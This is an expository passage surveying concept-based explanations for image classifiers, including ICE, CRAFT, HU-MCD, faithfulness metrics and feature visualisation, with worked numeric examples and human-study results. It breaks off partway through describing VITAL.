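# Concept-based explanations for image classifiers: concept visualisations paired with reference examples

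## Concept visualisations and the three kinds of reference example

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a photograph to one class from a fixed list. Many of the models in this literature use the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A concept-based explanation accounts for a classifier's output in terms of concepts, which are recurring visual patterns, such as "feather" or "water", that the classifier represents internally. Inside the network a concept is only a pattern of numbers, so every method needs a picture, called a concept visualisation, to show people what the concept stands for. Many methods also show a reference example, which is a known image, or a summary of known images, that the viewer can compare with a concept or a prediction.

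The three kinds of reference example serve different purposes. They are easier to tell apart if you know what the classifier computes and what the older kind of explanation leaves out.

### From photograph to class score

The layers of a classifier turn the pixels of a photograph, step by step, into an embedding: a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. The remaining layers turn the embedding into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, write this as f(x) = g(h(x)), where h takes the image x to its embedding a, and g takes the embedding to the scores. One can make the cut after any layer. If it falls just before the last layer, g is very simple. The score of a class is then a weighted sum of the numbers in the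 embedding,

y = a · w + b,

where w holds the weights for that class and b is a constant. So the arithmetic at the end is easy to follow. The trouble is that the single numbers in a rarely mean anything to a person, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

The most common explanation is a heatmap, which colours the regions of the photograph that contributed most to the score. It shows where the important pixels are, but not which property of those pixels mattered.

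In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) describe a classifier that estimated age from three portraits. It put one face in the group aged 3 to 7, another in the group aged 25 to 32 and the third in the group over 60, but the heatmap marked the region around the eyes each time. According to their analysis, large irides and round eyes counted towards the youngest group, while heavy wrinkles and pronounced tear sacs counted towards the oldest, which the heatmap does not show. They also discuss a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker. When they split the prediction into concepts, the dotted texture of the plumage contributed most, but the heatmap marked the head, with its black eye and red stripe. A viewer who sees only the heatmap may well conclude that the head decided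 the prediction, and cannot tell whether colour or shape mattered.

Heatmaps have the same problem with wrong predictions. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) shows a picture of an astronaut on the Moon that a network classified as a shovel. An ordinary heatmap can only mark regions of the picture. Concept maps make the error somewhat easier to understand by also attaching a concept to each region. The concepts here are "dirt", which is common in photographs of shovels, and "ski pants", which people often wear while clearing snow from a driveway.

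Some evidence suggests that viewers fill the gap in a heatmap with what they already believe. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier experiments in which people confidently found support for contradictory conclusions in identical explanations of this type. Achtibat and colleagues trained two classifiers, one of which had learned to rely on a thick black border around the image, and asked people to judge from an explanation whether the border had influenced a prediction. With concept heatmaps and example images, participants recognised the influence in 89.1% of the cases where it existed and correctly denied it in 72.6% of the cases where it did not. With Grad-CAM, the best of the four conventional heatmap methods in the study, the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%. With Integrated Gradients, another of the four, they were 53.7% and 49.7%,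 which is close to guessing, although these participants reported the highest confidence of all.

This is a good result for concept explanations, but participants knew beforehand which artefact to look for, which is seldom true in practice. The explanations also combined heatmaps with example images, so the study does not show how much of the gain came from the examples.

### Writing an embedding as a sum of concepts

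Concept-based methods start from the assumption that an embedding is approximately a sum of a few reusable parts:

a ≈ Σ uₖ vₖ.

Each vₖ is a concept direction, a list of numbers as long as the embedding. The directions are the same for every image, while the coefficient uₖ measures how strongly concept k is present in a given image. For a photograph without water, the coefficient for "water" should be near zero.

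The simplest choice is to treat every neuron as a concept. Then vₖ has a one in position k and zeros elsewhere, uₖ is the k-th number of the embedding, and the sum equals the embedding exactly. More often, an algorithm such as a matrix factorisation or a sparse autoencoder searches for the directions and coefficients that rebuild the embeddings of many images with the smallest error. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, show that the main extraction methods all solve this problem and differ only in their constraints, such as whether an image may have several concepts or only one. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) also treats it as well established that current methods are forms of sparse coding, meaning that they describe each embedding with a few active concepts from a large stock.

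The formula is approximate, so any explanation built on it can omit a concept that affects the score. More seriously, many different sets of directions rebuild the same embeddings equally well. Rocchi and colleagues point out that small changes in the settings of a sparse autoencoder can produce very different concepts with a similar error. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that one has found *the* concepts of a model. The concept names are even further removed from the model, because the algorithm returns only a direction, and a person (or lately a language model) looks at some images and calls it "feather".

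### Activation and relevance

The coefficient uₖ is the activation of a concept, and relevance is what the concept contributes to one particular output. A concept can have a large activation and hardly affect the prediction. Fel, Boutin and colleagues give the example of grass in a photograph of a St Bernard. The network may well represent the grass, since it takes up much of the picture, without needing it to recognise the dog.

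Just before the last layer, relevance follows directly from the two formulas above. Putting the sum of concepts in place of a gives

y ≈ Σ uₖ (vₖ · w) + b.

One unit of concept k adds vₖ · w to the class score, and we call this product the concept's class weight. The concept's contribution is its coefficient times its class weight, and deleting the concept from the embedding lowers the score by exactly this amount. Fel, Boutin and colleagues proved that, at this layer, several standard ways of scoring importance rank concepts in the best possible order for tests that remove or add concepts one at a time. At earlier layers the score is no longer a weighted sum of the embedding, so methods have to trace or estimate the contributions through the remaining layers.

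Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "flamingo" and the explanation lists three concepts. The example comes from *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023), where the flamingo concepts were feathers, red colour and water. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic short.

| Concept | Coefficient (activation) | Class weight for "flamingo" | Contribution (relevance) | Share |
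|---|---|---|---|---|
| feather | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.40 |
| red plumage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| water | 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 0.50 |

"Feather" and "water" are equally activated, but "water" has higher relevance because each unit of its activation adds more to the flamingo score. Half of the total contribution of 10 comes from the background.

Each class has its own weights, so the same photograph has a different set of contributions for each class, and some of these can be negative. (Shares like those in the table make sense only when all the contributions are positive.) Achtibat and colleagues found an example in a group of neurons that respond to buttons and keys. All of them became active on pictures of both laptops and remote controls, so someone who looked only at the activations would have called them redundant. But for the class "remote control", the neurons for round buttons counted in favour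 and the neuron for keyboard keys counted against, and for "laptop" the signs were almost reversed.

### A reference for a concept, for an image or for a class

The table still consists of words and numbers. To understand the row "water", a viewer needs to see what this direction responds to. The usual way to show this is to sort a collection of images by their coefficient for the concept and display those with the highest values, often cropped to the relevant part. These images, called concept exemplars, show what the concept looks like.

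Most concept visualisations are already of this kind. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, describe a concept as a pattern in the network paired with a form that people can understand, and note that this form usually consists of examples. Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, still show each concept by the crops that activate it most. Large sparse autoencoders can have over 100,000 units, too many to inspect by hand. According to *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026), the most common procedure for naming these units still begins by collecting the samples that activate a unit, and a language model then proposes a name. The main exception is the synthetic image, which an algorithm generates to produce a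 strong response.

The designs differ in whether the reference is attached to a concept, the input image or a class. Sorting them by whether they include reference examples works poorly, since nearly all of them contain known images somewhere.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested how well exemplars convey a concept, using an early method that cuts images into segments and groups similar ones. They asked about 30 people to pick the odd one out among six images. On average, participants got 14.9 of 15 questions right for the extracted concepts and 14.6 of 15 for concepts that people had labelled by hand. They agreed less when asked to describe a concept in one word. On average, 56% chose the most frequent word or a synonym; for one set of segments, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". The high score for the extracted concepts is perhaps not surprising, because the method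 discards segments that fit their group badly. The variation in names seems more useful, because it suggests that a set of exemplars can look uniform and still leave unclear which of its common features defines the concept.

Reference examples can also be chosen by activation or by relevance, as the images in which a concept is most active or those in which it contributed most to a prediction. Achtibat and colleagues compared the two for some neurons that mattered to the class "safe". The most active images suggested white strokes of any sort, which was not wrong but did not reveal how the network used the neurons. The most relevant images showed that it used them mainly for white strokes in written characters. This led the researchers to faint watermarks on the training photographs of several classes, including "safe", "whistle" and "can opener".

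A nearest neighbour is matched to the whole input photograph. The method computes the distance between the embedding of the input and the embedding of every training image, and shows the closest one, which is the image the model treats as most similar. For the flamingo, this might be another pale bird in shallow water. The comparison uses embeddings because distances between raw inputs describe the data and say little about the model, as Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) note in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey of explanations that use real images.

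A neighbour does not show why the model treats it as similar to the input. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round. A person may assume that the colour makes them similar while the model relies on the shape. The picture alone also does not show whether the model assigns the neighbour to another class, or whether the neighbour is quite far from the input because training data are sparse in that region.

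A class-level reference shows what is typical of a class, so that a viewer can judge whether the classifier's use of concepts is usual for that class. Neighbours and class-level references are easy to confuse because both often appear as a single training photograph. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI systems to end users, distinguishes a similar example, which must share the input's features but may have a different prediction, from a typical example, which must share the prediction but may have different features. *EUCA* also includes the counterfactual example, which has similar features and a different prediction. This is close to what a viewer needs to compare the chosen class with a rival class.

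*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) argues that examples for lay viewers should represent their class clearly as well as being close to the input. That seems right if the viewer wants to know what a flamingo generally looks like. But a photograph can look typical without revealing anything about the model, and Poché and colleagues observe that most methods for choosing typical images do not use the model. Judging the model's use of concepts requires a summary of the contributions it assigned to them across many images of the class. The class prototypes of Dreyer and colleagues provide this summary, with the closest training image as illustration.

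Without something of this kind, the flamingo explanation is incomplete. The viewer knows that the shares are 0.40, 0.10 and 0.50, and can look at enough exemplars of water to be sure what "water" means. But Dreyer and colleagues point out that it is still unclear whether such a mixture is to be expected. Perhaps most flamingos in the training set stand in lakes, and the model regularly draws half of its evidence from the lake. Or perhaps it normally relies on red plumage, and this bird is so pale that the model relied more on the background. The list of concepts for this photograph would be the same in both cases. The nearest neighbour does not settle the question, because an unusual photograph may have an equally unusual neighbour.

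## ICE and CRAFT: concepts shown as image crops

The simplest concept-based explanation shows exemplars for each concept and no other reference examples. ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanations) and CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation Factorization for Explainability) are the usual representatives of this design. Both build on ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanations), the segment-grouping method whose exemplars did well in the odd-one-out test.

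### ACE and its clusters

ACE starts from a set of images of one class; on ImageNet, 50 were enough. It cuts each image into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that the pieces range from textures through object parts to whole objects. It resizes each piece to the classifier's input size, pads it with a constant colour and computes its embedding at a late layer. K-means clustering then groups pieces with similar embeddings. ACE drops the outliers and treats each remaining group as a concept. To score a concept, ACE computes the share of class images whose class score would rise if their embeddings moved slightly towards that concept.

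This approach is appealing because nobody has to think of the concept beforehand. Ghorbani and colleagues used it to find that a network recognised basketball more by the players' jerseys than by the ball. Of the 50 training images they inspected from that class, 48 contained a jersey.

But clustering puts a piece that shows both feathers and water into only one group, and it leaves pieces that fit no group out of the explanation. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, object that it is hard to get back to the model's prediction from ACE's clusters, and therefore hard to tell how much information the clustering loses. They proposed ICE to solve this problem.

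### Non-negative matrix factorisation, step by step

ICE works on the classifier's last convolutional layer, which represents an image as a small grid of positions with a list of numbers for each. In most such networks, these numbers are never negative because the preceding operation sets negative values to zero.

1. Collect images of one class, run them through the classifier, and write the list for every grid position as one row of a table A.
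2. Choose the number of concepts, and look for two smaller tables U and V, both without negative entries, whose product is as close as possible to A.
3. Read each row of V as a concept direction, and each row of U as the coefficients of one position.
4. For each concept, show the images with the highest average coefficient and highlight only the regions where the concept is strong.
5. For a new image, keep V fixed and compute only the new coefficients.

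The second step is non-negative matrix factorisation:

minimise ‖A − UV‖² subject to U ≥ 0 and V ≥ 0.

Algorithms usually alternate between improving U with V fixed and improving V with U fixed. Each step is easy, but solving for U and V together is not easy, and the result can depend on the starting point.

Suppose that embeddings have only three numbers and that we have four crops from flamingo photographs. The numbers are again invented.

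| Crop | Embedding | Coefficient of concept 1 | Coefficient of concept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| wing | (4, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| open lake | (0, 3, 6) | 0 | 3 |
| belly just above the water | (2, 2, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| bird far out in the lake | (2, 3, 4) | 1 | 2 |

Two concepts with the directions (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) reproduce the four embeddings exactly. For the last crop, 1 × (2, 1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 2) = (2, 3, 4). The wing crop scores highest for concept 1 and the open lake crop for concept 2, so a viewer would probably call the concepts "feather" and "water". The middle number of the embedding is high for both, so that neuron would be hard to interpret on its own.

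Suppose a new photograph has the embedding (3, 6, 3). With the directions fixed, the best non-negative fit has a coefficient of 2 for each concept. This gives (4, 4, 4) and leaves a remainder of (−1, 2, −1). If the flamingo class has the weights (0.5, 1, 0.75), the class weights of the two concepts are 2 and 2.5, as in the earlier flamingo table, and the concepts contribute 4 + 5 = 9 to the score. The full embedding contributes 9.75, so 0.75 comes from the remainder, which belongs to no concept and isn't illustrated by any crop. Because the classifier only averages and adds after this layer, ICE can calculate both parts exactly, and a concept's class weight is the same for every image.

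### Why the concepts look like parts

Non-negative concepts can only add to one another. If one concept contained something absent from a crop, no other concept could subtract it, so the factorisation tends to find pieces that occur in many crops.

Principal component analysis (PCA), a common alternative, has no such restriction. On the four crops above, its main direction would have a negative first number and a positive third one, with the wing at one end and the lake at the other. The exemplars from the top end would show water, but the direction would mean something like "water instead of feathers", which is much harder to show in pictures. Clustering could put a faint lake crop with the embedding (0, 1, 2) in a different group from (0, 3, 6), even though the two differ only in strength.

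The constraint helps separate the concepts but does not guarantee that each direction represents only one. If the wing and the open lake were missing from the table, every crop would contain both feathers and water. The two directions could then be (2, 2, 2) and (2, 3, 4), which would fit perfectly even though both "concepts" would be mixtures. Separating the concepts therefore depends on having some crops that isolate each one. The method also needs non-negative activations, which rules out some newer architectures, such as many vision transformers.

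Zhang and colleagues compared factorisation, clustering and PCA in two ways. They first replaced the network's embeddings with each method's reconstructions and checked how well the rest of the network reproduced its original outputs. PCA did best, with non-negative factorisation close behind and clustering last. They then showed 157 people a photograph with one highlighted region and asked which of five sets of exemplars the region matched. For ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) on ImageNet, participants chose correctly 74.4% of the time with non-negative factorisation, 66.3% with clustering and 37.8% with PCA, where guessing would give 20%. Factorisation beat PCA for all three classifiers in the study, but its advantage over clustering was statistically significant for only one.

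PCA thus gave more accurate reconstructions but less understandable concepts. Participants' confidence hardly reflected this difference on the ResNet-50 task, where those who saw PCA concepts reported 78.3% confidence, against 77.7% for non-negative factorisation. How well viewers feel they understand a set of exemplars seems to be a poor guide to whether the set conveys a definite concept.

### CRAFT: random crops, sub-concepts and importance

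Fel and colleagues' CRAFT keeps the factorisation but changes its input. It collects the images that the model assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong, because the aim is to explain the model, not the labels. It cuts random crops from these images, enlarges each to the model's input size and averages its activations over the grid to get one embedding per crop. Using crops avoids ACE's padding, and many modern classifiers were trained with crops anyway. After the factorisation, CRAFT shows the crops with the highest coefficients. For the class "chain saw", these seemed to show the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

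For a new photograph, CRAFT solves the same fitting problem as in the worked example. It can also trace each coefficient back to the pixels and draw a separate heatmap for each concept. (The researchers generated synthetic images of the concepts as well, and these agreed with the crops.)

The "recursive" part of CRAFT's name refers to how it separates concepts that may have merged in late layers. A classifier gradually pulls images of the same class together, so several concepts may have become one near the output. If the crops for a concept look mixed, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for it, computes their activations at an earlier layer, and factorises those into sub-concepts. Fel and colleagues tested these with 36 machine-learning experts and 37 laypeople, who had to find an intruder among five crops. Experts' accuracy rose from 70.2% with concepts to 74.8%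 with sub-concepts, but the difference was not statistically significant. Laypeople's accuracy rose from 61.1% to 67.0%, which was barely significant. When asked which group a crop fitted better, both audiences preferred the sub-concept to its parent about three times in four.

CRAFT scores importance by disturbing the concepts. It multiplies each coefficient by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the embedding, runs the rest of the network, and repeats this many times. The importance of a concept, called its total Sobol index, is the share of the variation in the output that one can trace to this concept, alone or in interaction with others:

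Sₖ = E[Var(y | all other multipliers fixed)] / Var(y).

At the last layer, we can calculate the indices by hand. The three flamingo concepts in the earlier table contributed 4, 1 and 5 to the score. Multiplying a contribution c by a uniform random number gives a variance of c²/12, so the indices are 16/42, 1/42 and 25/42, or about 0.38, 0.02 and 0.60. The concepts' shares of the total contribution were 0.40, 0.10 and 0.50. The order is the same, but the index makes small contributions look smaller. A contribution of −4 would also have the same index as +4, so a viewer who sees only the index cannot tell whether a concept counted for or against the class.

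Sobol indices also work at earlier layers, where contributions do not simply add up. In tests on more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in order of their Sobol indices reduced the class score faster than removing them in order of ACE's scores.

### What people learn from the crops

Fel and colleagues also tested whether the explanations help people predict what a classifier will do. They used an existing benchmark in which participants study images with the model's predictions and an explanation, then guess the model's decision on new images. The utility score is their accuracy divided by that of people who trained without explanations, so a value above 1 means the explanation helped. The tasks were to detect a bias in a classifier of huskies and wolves, to work out how a model classifies leaves that laypeople find hard to tell apart, and to understand a model's errors on two species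 of fox.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT, crops and heatmaps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT, crops only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Saliency heatmap | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

To the researchers' knowledge, this was the first systematic comparison of concept-based explanations with heatmaps. The crops-only condition is the most interesting here because it isolates the concept exemplars. On the husky task, the exemplars alone did slightly better than the best heatmap, and adding the location of each concept raised the score further. On the leaves, CRAFT differed little from the better heatmaps. On the foxes, no method helped, and people who had seen CRAFT did somewhat worse than people who had seen no explanation. This pattern suggests that crops help most when the model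 relies on something conspicuous that a person can name.

Later studies looked mainly at whether people can recognise the concepts. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) introduced HU-MCD, which returns to segments but gets them from the Segment Anything Model, a network trained to outline objects. HU-MCD makes the classifier ignore everything outside the segment, so no padding colour affects the embedding. As in an earlier method, MCD, each concept is a small set of directions instead of a single one.

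In their study, 41 participants matched a highlighted region to one of five concepts. They succeeded in 70.2% of cases with HU-MCD, 42.9% with ACE and 31.2% with MCD. They called 67% of the HU-MCD concepts recognisable, against 46% for ACE and 50% for MCD. MCD's accuracy was low even though its concepts were fairly recognisable, because many of its concepts for a class looked alike and people could not tell them apart. The study covered ten classes and did not include CRAFT.

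*Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, a 2026 workshop paper by Bianchi, Campi and colleagues, compares its method with CRAFT. The method, Activation-Based Concepts, replaces random cropping with crops around the regions where the network is most active, usually three to eight per image. It factorises the crops' embeddings as CRAFT does, tries several numbers of concepts, and keeps the set whose exemplars are most similar to each other. It then discards concepts with dissimilar exemplars and can merge concepts whose directions are nearly the same.

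The researchers had 217 people match an example image to one of three groups of five crops, and analysed 216 of the responses. The average score was 94.9% for Activation-Based Concepts and 69.3% for CRAFT. Some of this difference follows from the design of the test. CRAFT extracted ten concepts per class by default, and for many classes some of these overlapped, so a participant could see two groups that showed much the same thing. Activation-Based Concepts removes such duplicates, as well as the incoherent concepts that would be hardest to match. This makes the explanation easier to read, but a classifier may well use an incoherent concept, and filtering it out leaves part of the model unexplained. In a test that blanked out the concepts in the input image, the two methods performed about equally.

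### Whether the concepts account for the output

People's ability to match crops to concepts does not show that the concepts explain the prediction. In their 2026 conference paper, *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja argue that researchers have overestimated faithfulness because they measured it badly.

They first criticise the deletion test, which removes important concepts and checks how far the score or the accuracy falls. Setting a concept to zero or painting over its pixels may not remove it cleanly, and may produce an input unlike anything in the network's training data, which makes the output unpredictable. This concern is serious for deletions in the image and at earlier layers. It is weaker for deletions in the embedding just before the last layer, because that layer computes a weighted sum, which behaves the same way for any input.

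They also criticise tests, such as the one Zhang and colleagues used, that rebuild the embedding from the concepts and feed it to the original network. These tests ignore the importance scores shown to the viewer. When Kumar and Ahuja replaced correct importance scores with random ones, the measured faithfulness was still perfect.

Their own measure, called SURF, uses only what the explanation contains. For each class it multiplies the coefficient of every concept by its importance and adds the results,

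ŷ = Σ αₖ uₖ,

where αₖ is the importance of concept k for that class. This is roughly the arithmetic that a person would do to get from the explanation to the prediction. SURF then compares the resulting scores with the model's real ones across all classes. One of its two error measures converts the scores to probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences, so that 0 means identical probabilities and 1 means no overlap. If the model gives three classes 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 and the explanation gives them 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30, the error is (0.40 + 0.12 + 0.28) / 2 = 0.40, although both choose the same class.

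Kumar and Ahuja tested seven methods with five concepts per class on a ResNet-50 they had adapted to Caltech-101, which has about a hundred object classes. The table shows four of the methods and their control explanation, which uses random concepts and random importance scores.

| Explanation | Probability error | Same top class | Rank correlation of class scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.366 |
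| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
| Random | 0.883 | 1.3% | 0.00 |

CRAFT's probability error is almost the same as that of random concepts, yet CRAFT picks the model's preferred class nine times out of ten. This can happen if the explanation gives that class a slight lead while the model is nearly certain of it. Kumar and Ahuja attribute much of the problem to ICE and CRAFT extracting separate concepts for each class, using only images of that class. To score all the classes for one photograph, SURF has to apply the concepts of about a hundred other classes to an image they do not fit. Kumar and Ahuja also say that some methods, including ICE and HU-MCD, account for the full score only by including a remainder that the viewer never sees, like the 0.75 in the worked example.

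In CRAFT's defence, it is meant to explain why an image received one particular class, not to account for the scores of all the others. Sobol indices are also shares of variance, without a sign or the units of a class score, so it is not surprising that they work badly as multipliers. Some of the error may therefore be a matter of scale, but not all of it, because rank correlation ignores the overall size of the scores and is also very low. The limit of five concepts is not a good explanation either, because ICE and CRAFT improved only slightly, or got worse, when Kumar and Ahuja allowed more. However, SURF applies only to the last layer, so it does not assess CRAFT's sub-concepts, and it does not measure whether people understand the concepts.

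On balance, the criticism counts against treating a short list of concepts and importance scores as a calculation of the output, but it does not show that the crops misrepresent what a direction responds to. The problem matters most to someone who wants to know why the model preferred one class to another, because these explanations are weakest for the scores of the other classes.

### What the crops leave open about one photograph

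Even a perfectly faithful explanation of this kind cannot show whether the mixture of concepts in a flamingo photograph is usual for its class. The crops are the same for every photograph of the class and show extreme cases, so readers cannot use them to tell whether a coefficient of 2 for "water" is usual.

CRAFT's importance scores for a whole class help a little, since they indicate how much the model generally relies on each concept. But an average may not match any actual photograph. If water supplies half of the evidence in pictures of wading flamingos and none in pictures of flying ones, and the two are equally common, the average is a quarter. A photograph in which water supplies half of the evidence would look unusual compared with that average, although it is normal for a wading flamingo.

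The same difficulty arises when the network makes an error. Bianchi and colleagues describe a volcano that a network classified as a traffic light. The most important concept had exemplars of traffic lights hanging from cables, and its heatmap marked the electricity cables in the volcano picture. The next concept showed cars on a road. Bianchi and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the training set may contain too few volcanoes in urban settings. But the crops come from images of traffic lights, so they cannot show how the network normally recognises a volcano, or whether it was trained on any images of volcanoes behind cables.

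## Synthetic concept images shown with natural photographs

A crop with a high coefficient for "water" may also contain reeds, a bird's leg and evening light, so the viewer has to guess which of these matters. Feature visualisation is meant to avoid this by generating an image that ideally contains only what activates the concept. Researchers often show these synthetic images alongside photographs, hoping that each makes up for the other's weaknesses.

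### How feature visualisation works

The usual procedure changes the image and leaves the classifier alone.

1. Start from an image of random noise.
2. Run it through the classifier and record the activation of the chosen unit. This may be a neuron, a channel (one entry of the embedding, averaged over all grid positions) or the direction of an extracted concept.
3. Compute the gradient, which tells us for every pixel how much the activation would change if the pixel became slightly brighter.
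4. Shift all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeat from step 2.

With no other constraint, this tends to produce noisy pictures that people cannot interpret. Most methods therefore add regularisation, a penalty or restriction that favours natural-looking images. The objective becomes

maximise s(x) − λR(x),

where s(x) is the activation of the unit on image x, R(x) is the penalty, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

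The penalty affects what the viewer sees. Suppose an image has only two pixels, p and q, and the unit's activation is 12p + 6q. Brighter pixels always raise the activation, so we need at least a penalty on brightness, say p² + q². The best image, which maximises activation minus penalty, is then p = 6 and q = 3, with an activation of 90. If we also penalise differences between neighbouring pixels by adding (p − q)², the best image becomes p = 5 and q = 4, and the activation drops to 84. The unit is the same, but our preference for smooth images has reduced the difference between the pixels by two thirds.

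*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) traces how regularisation developed. Early methods penalised local variation, blurred the image during optimisation, or required the activation to survive small transformations. A later, widely used method optimises the image as a sum of waves (its Fourier representation) instead of pixel by pixel, which reduces fine noise. MACO (2023) fixes the strength of each wave at its value for a typical photograph and changes only how the waves line up. Other researchers used generative models, which produce much more realistic images but make it hard to tell which parts come from the classifier and which from the generator.

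### The experiments of 2020 and 2021

Advocates of synthetic images argued that they isolate what causes a unit to respond, whereas photographs contain misleading correlations. For instance, dogs' eyes usually appear in dogs' faces, so photographs alone may not reveal which of the two a unit detects. Two experiments tested whether this supposed advantage helps people. Both used InceptionV1, an older convolutional network, and synthetic images from the 2017 Fourier-based method.

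In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants two new photographs and asked which one strongly activated a given channel of a convolutional neural network (CNN). For reference, participants also saw nine images that activated the channel most and nine that activated it least. These reference images were either synthetic images or photographs, and a control condition had none. The first experiment covered 45 channels and had 10 participants, all familiar with CNNs. The second had 23 participants, 13 of them laypeople, and also varied the number and type of reference images.

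Natural photographs, included as a simple baseline, clearly outperformed the synthetic images. Participants were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster. Laypeople did about as well as experts. Choosing channels with especially clear synthetic images made no significant difference.

The test may have favoured photographs, because the images to be judged were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations mainly have to account for how units behave on natural inputs. This seems a fair defence of the test as a measure of usefulness, but it doesn't settle whether synthetic images are better at separating what activates a unit from what usually appears alongside it.

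Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, addressed this with a different task. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square patch covering part of the image. They placed one patch where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. Someone who knows that a channel responds to eyes rather than whole faces should be able to do this.

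The main experiment covered 18 channels, with 50 crowdworkers in each of five conditions. As references, participants saw nine synthetic images, nine photographs, a mixture of five photographs and four synthetic images, nine photographs blurred outside the most important region, or nothing. The table gives the accuracies from both papers; guessing would give 50% throughout.

| Task and references | None | Synthetic | Photographs | Mixed |
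|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment, nine strongest and nine weakest | near 50% | 82% | 92% | – |
| Second experiment, nine strongest and nine weakest | – | 72% | 91% | – |
| Second experiment, one strongest | – | 64% | 73% | – |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, online repeat of the first task | – | 65% | 84% | – |
| Covered-patch task, nine strongest | 60% | 67% | 66–67% | 66–67% |

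The blurred photographs gave a similar result to the others in the last row. Only the condition without references differed significantly from the rest. So synthetic images helped a little on the task that should have suited them best, but no more than photographs did, and combining the two did not help more.

The covered-patch task may not have been sensitive enough to detect a small advantage. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points above the crowdworkers, which suggests that even a careful participant could not do much better. A participant could also score 63% without any references by choosing the copy whose patch hid less of the main object. The mixed condition replaced some photographs with synthetic images instead of adding to them, so it does not show how well participants would do with a full set of both.

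These results are now mainly of historical interest. They cover one method of feature visualisation and the channels of one network, and a channel often mixes several concepts. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, later found a flaw in the first task. They repeated a version of it with two other networks, but replaced the strongest photographs with ones from the middle of the activation range, which carried almost no information about the unit. Participants should have had to guess, but they still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because the weakest images let them rule out one of the answers.

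Some of the accuracies in the table therefore probably overstate understanding. The ranking is more reliable, because participants were also more accurate with photographs than with synthetic images when they saw a single strong image and no weak ones.

### LENS: photographs on request

The LENS Project website pairs synthetic concept images with crops of natural photographs. It covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes for one ResNet-50, using CRAFT to find the concepts and MACO to generate the synthetic images. The page for each class shows its ten most important concepts, each as one synthetic image with an importance score. Clicking an image opens the crops that activate the concept. A score of 30% means the concept supplies 30% of the summed class scores over all the images the model assigned to the class.

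For "espresso", the concepts include black coffee, foam, latte art and a handle, which the developers describe as a bias. A user can scan ten small pictures quickly and look at photographs only where something seems odd. But users first see a single synthetic image for each concept, which was the least informative reference in Borowski and colleagues' second experiment. MACO is a newer method, so that result may not apply to it, but showing the crops first and offering the synthetic image on request seems safer.

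### VITAL: synthetic images fitted to photographs

VITAL links synthetic images and photographs more closely by using the photographs to make the synthetic image. Görgün and colleagues adjust the image until the distribution of its activations inside the network matches that of a set of real reference images, rather than maximising an activation.

VITAL runs the synthetic image and a set of reference images through the network and compares their activations channel by channel at several layers. For a class, the references are 50 random training images of that class. For a neuron or an extracted concept, they are the image patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph.

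The comparison ignores where in the image an activation occurs. Suppose a channel has three grid positions, and two reference images have the activations (2, 0, 4) and (6, 2, 4) there. Sorting each list gives (0, 2, 4) and (2, 4, 6), with the average (1, 3, 5). If the synthetic image has the activations (6, 1, 8), VITAL puts the averages in the same order of size, which gives the target (3, 1, 5). The loss is the mean squared difference,

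((6 − 3)² + (1 − 1)² + (8 − 5)²) / 3 = 6,

and the optimisation changes the pixels to reduce it.

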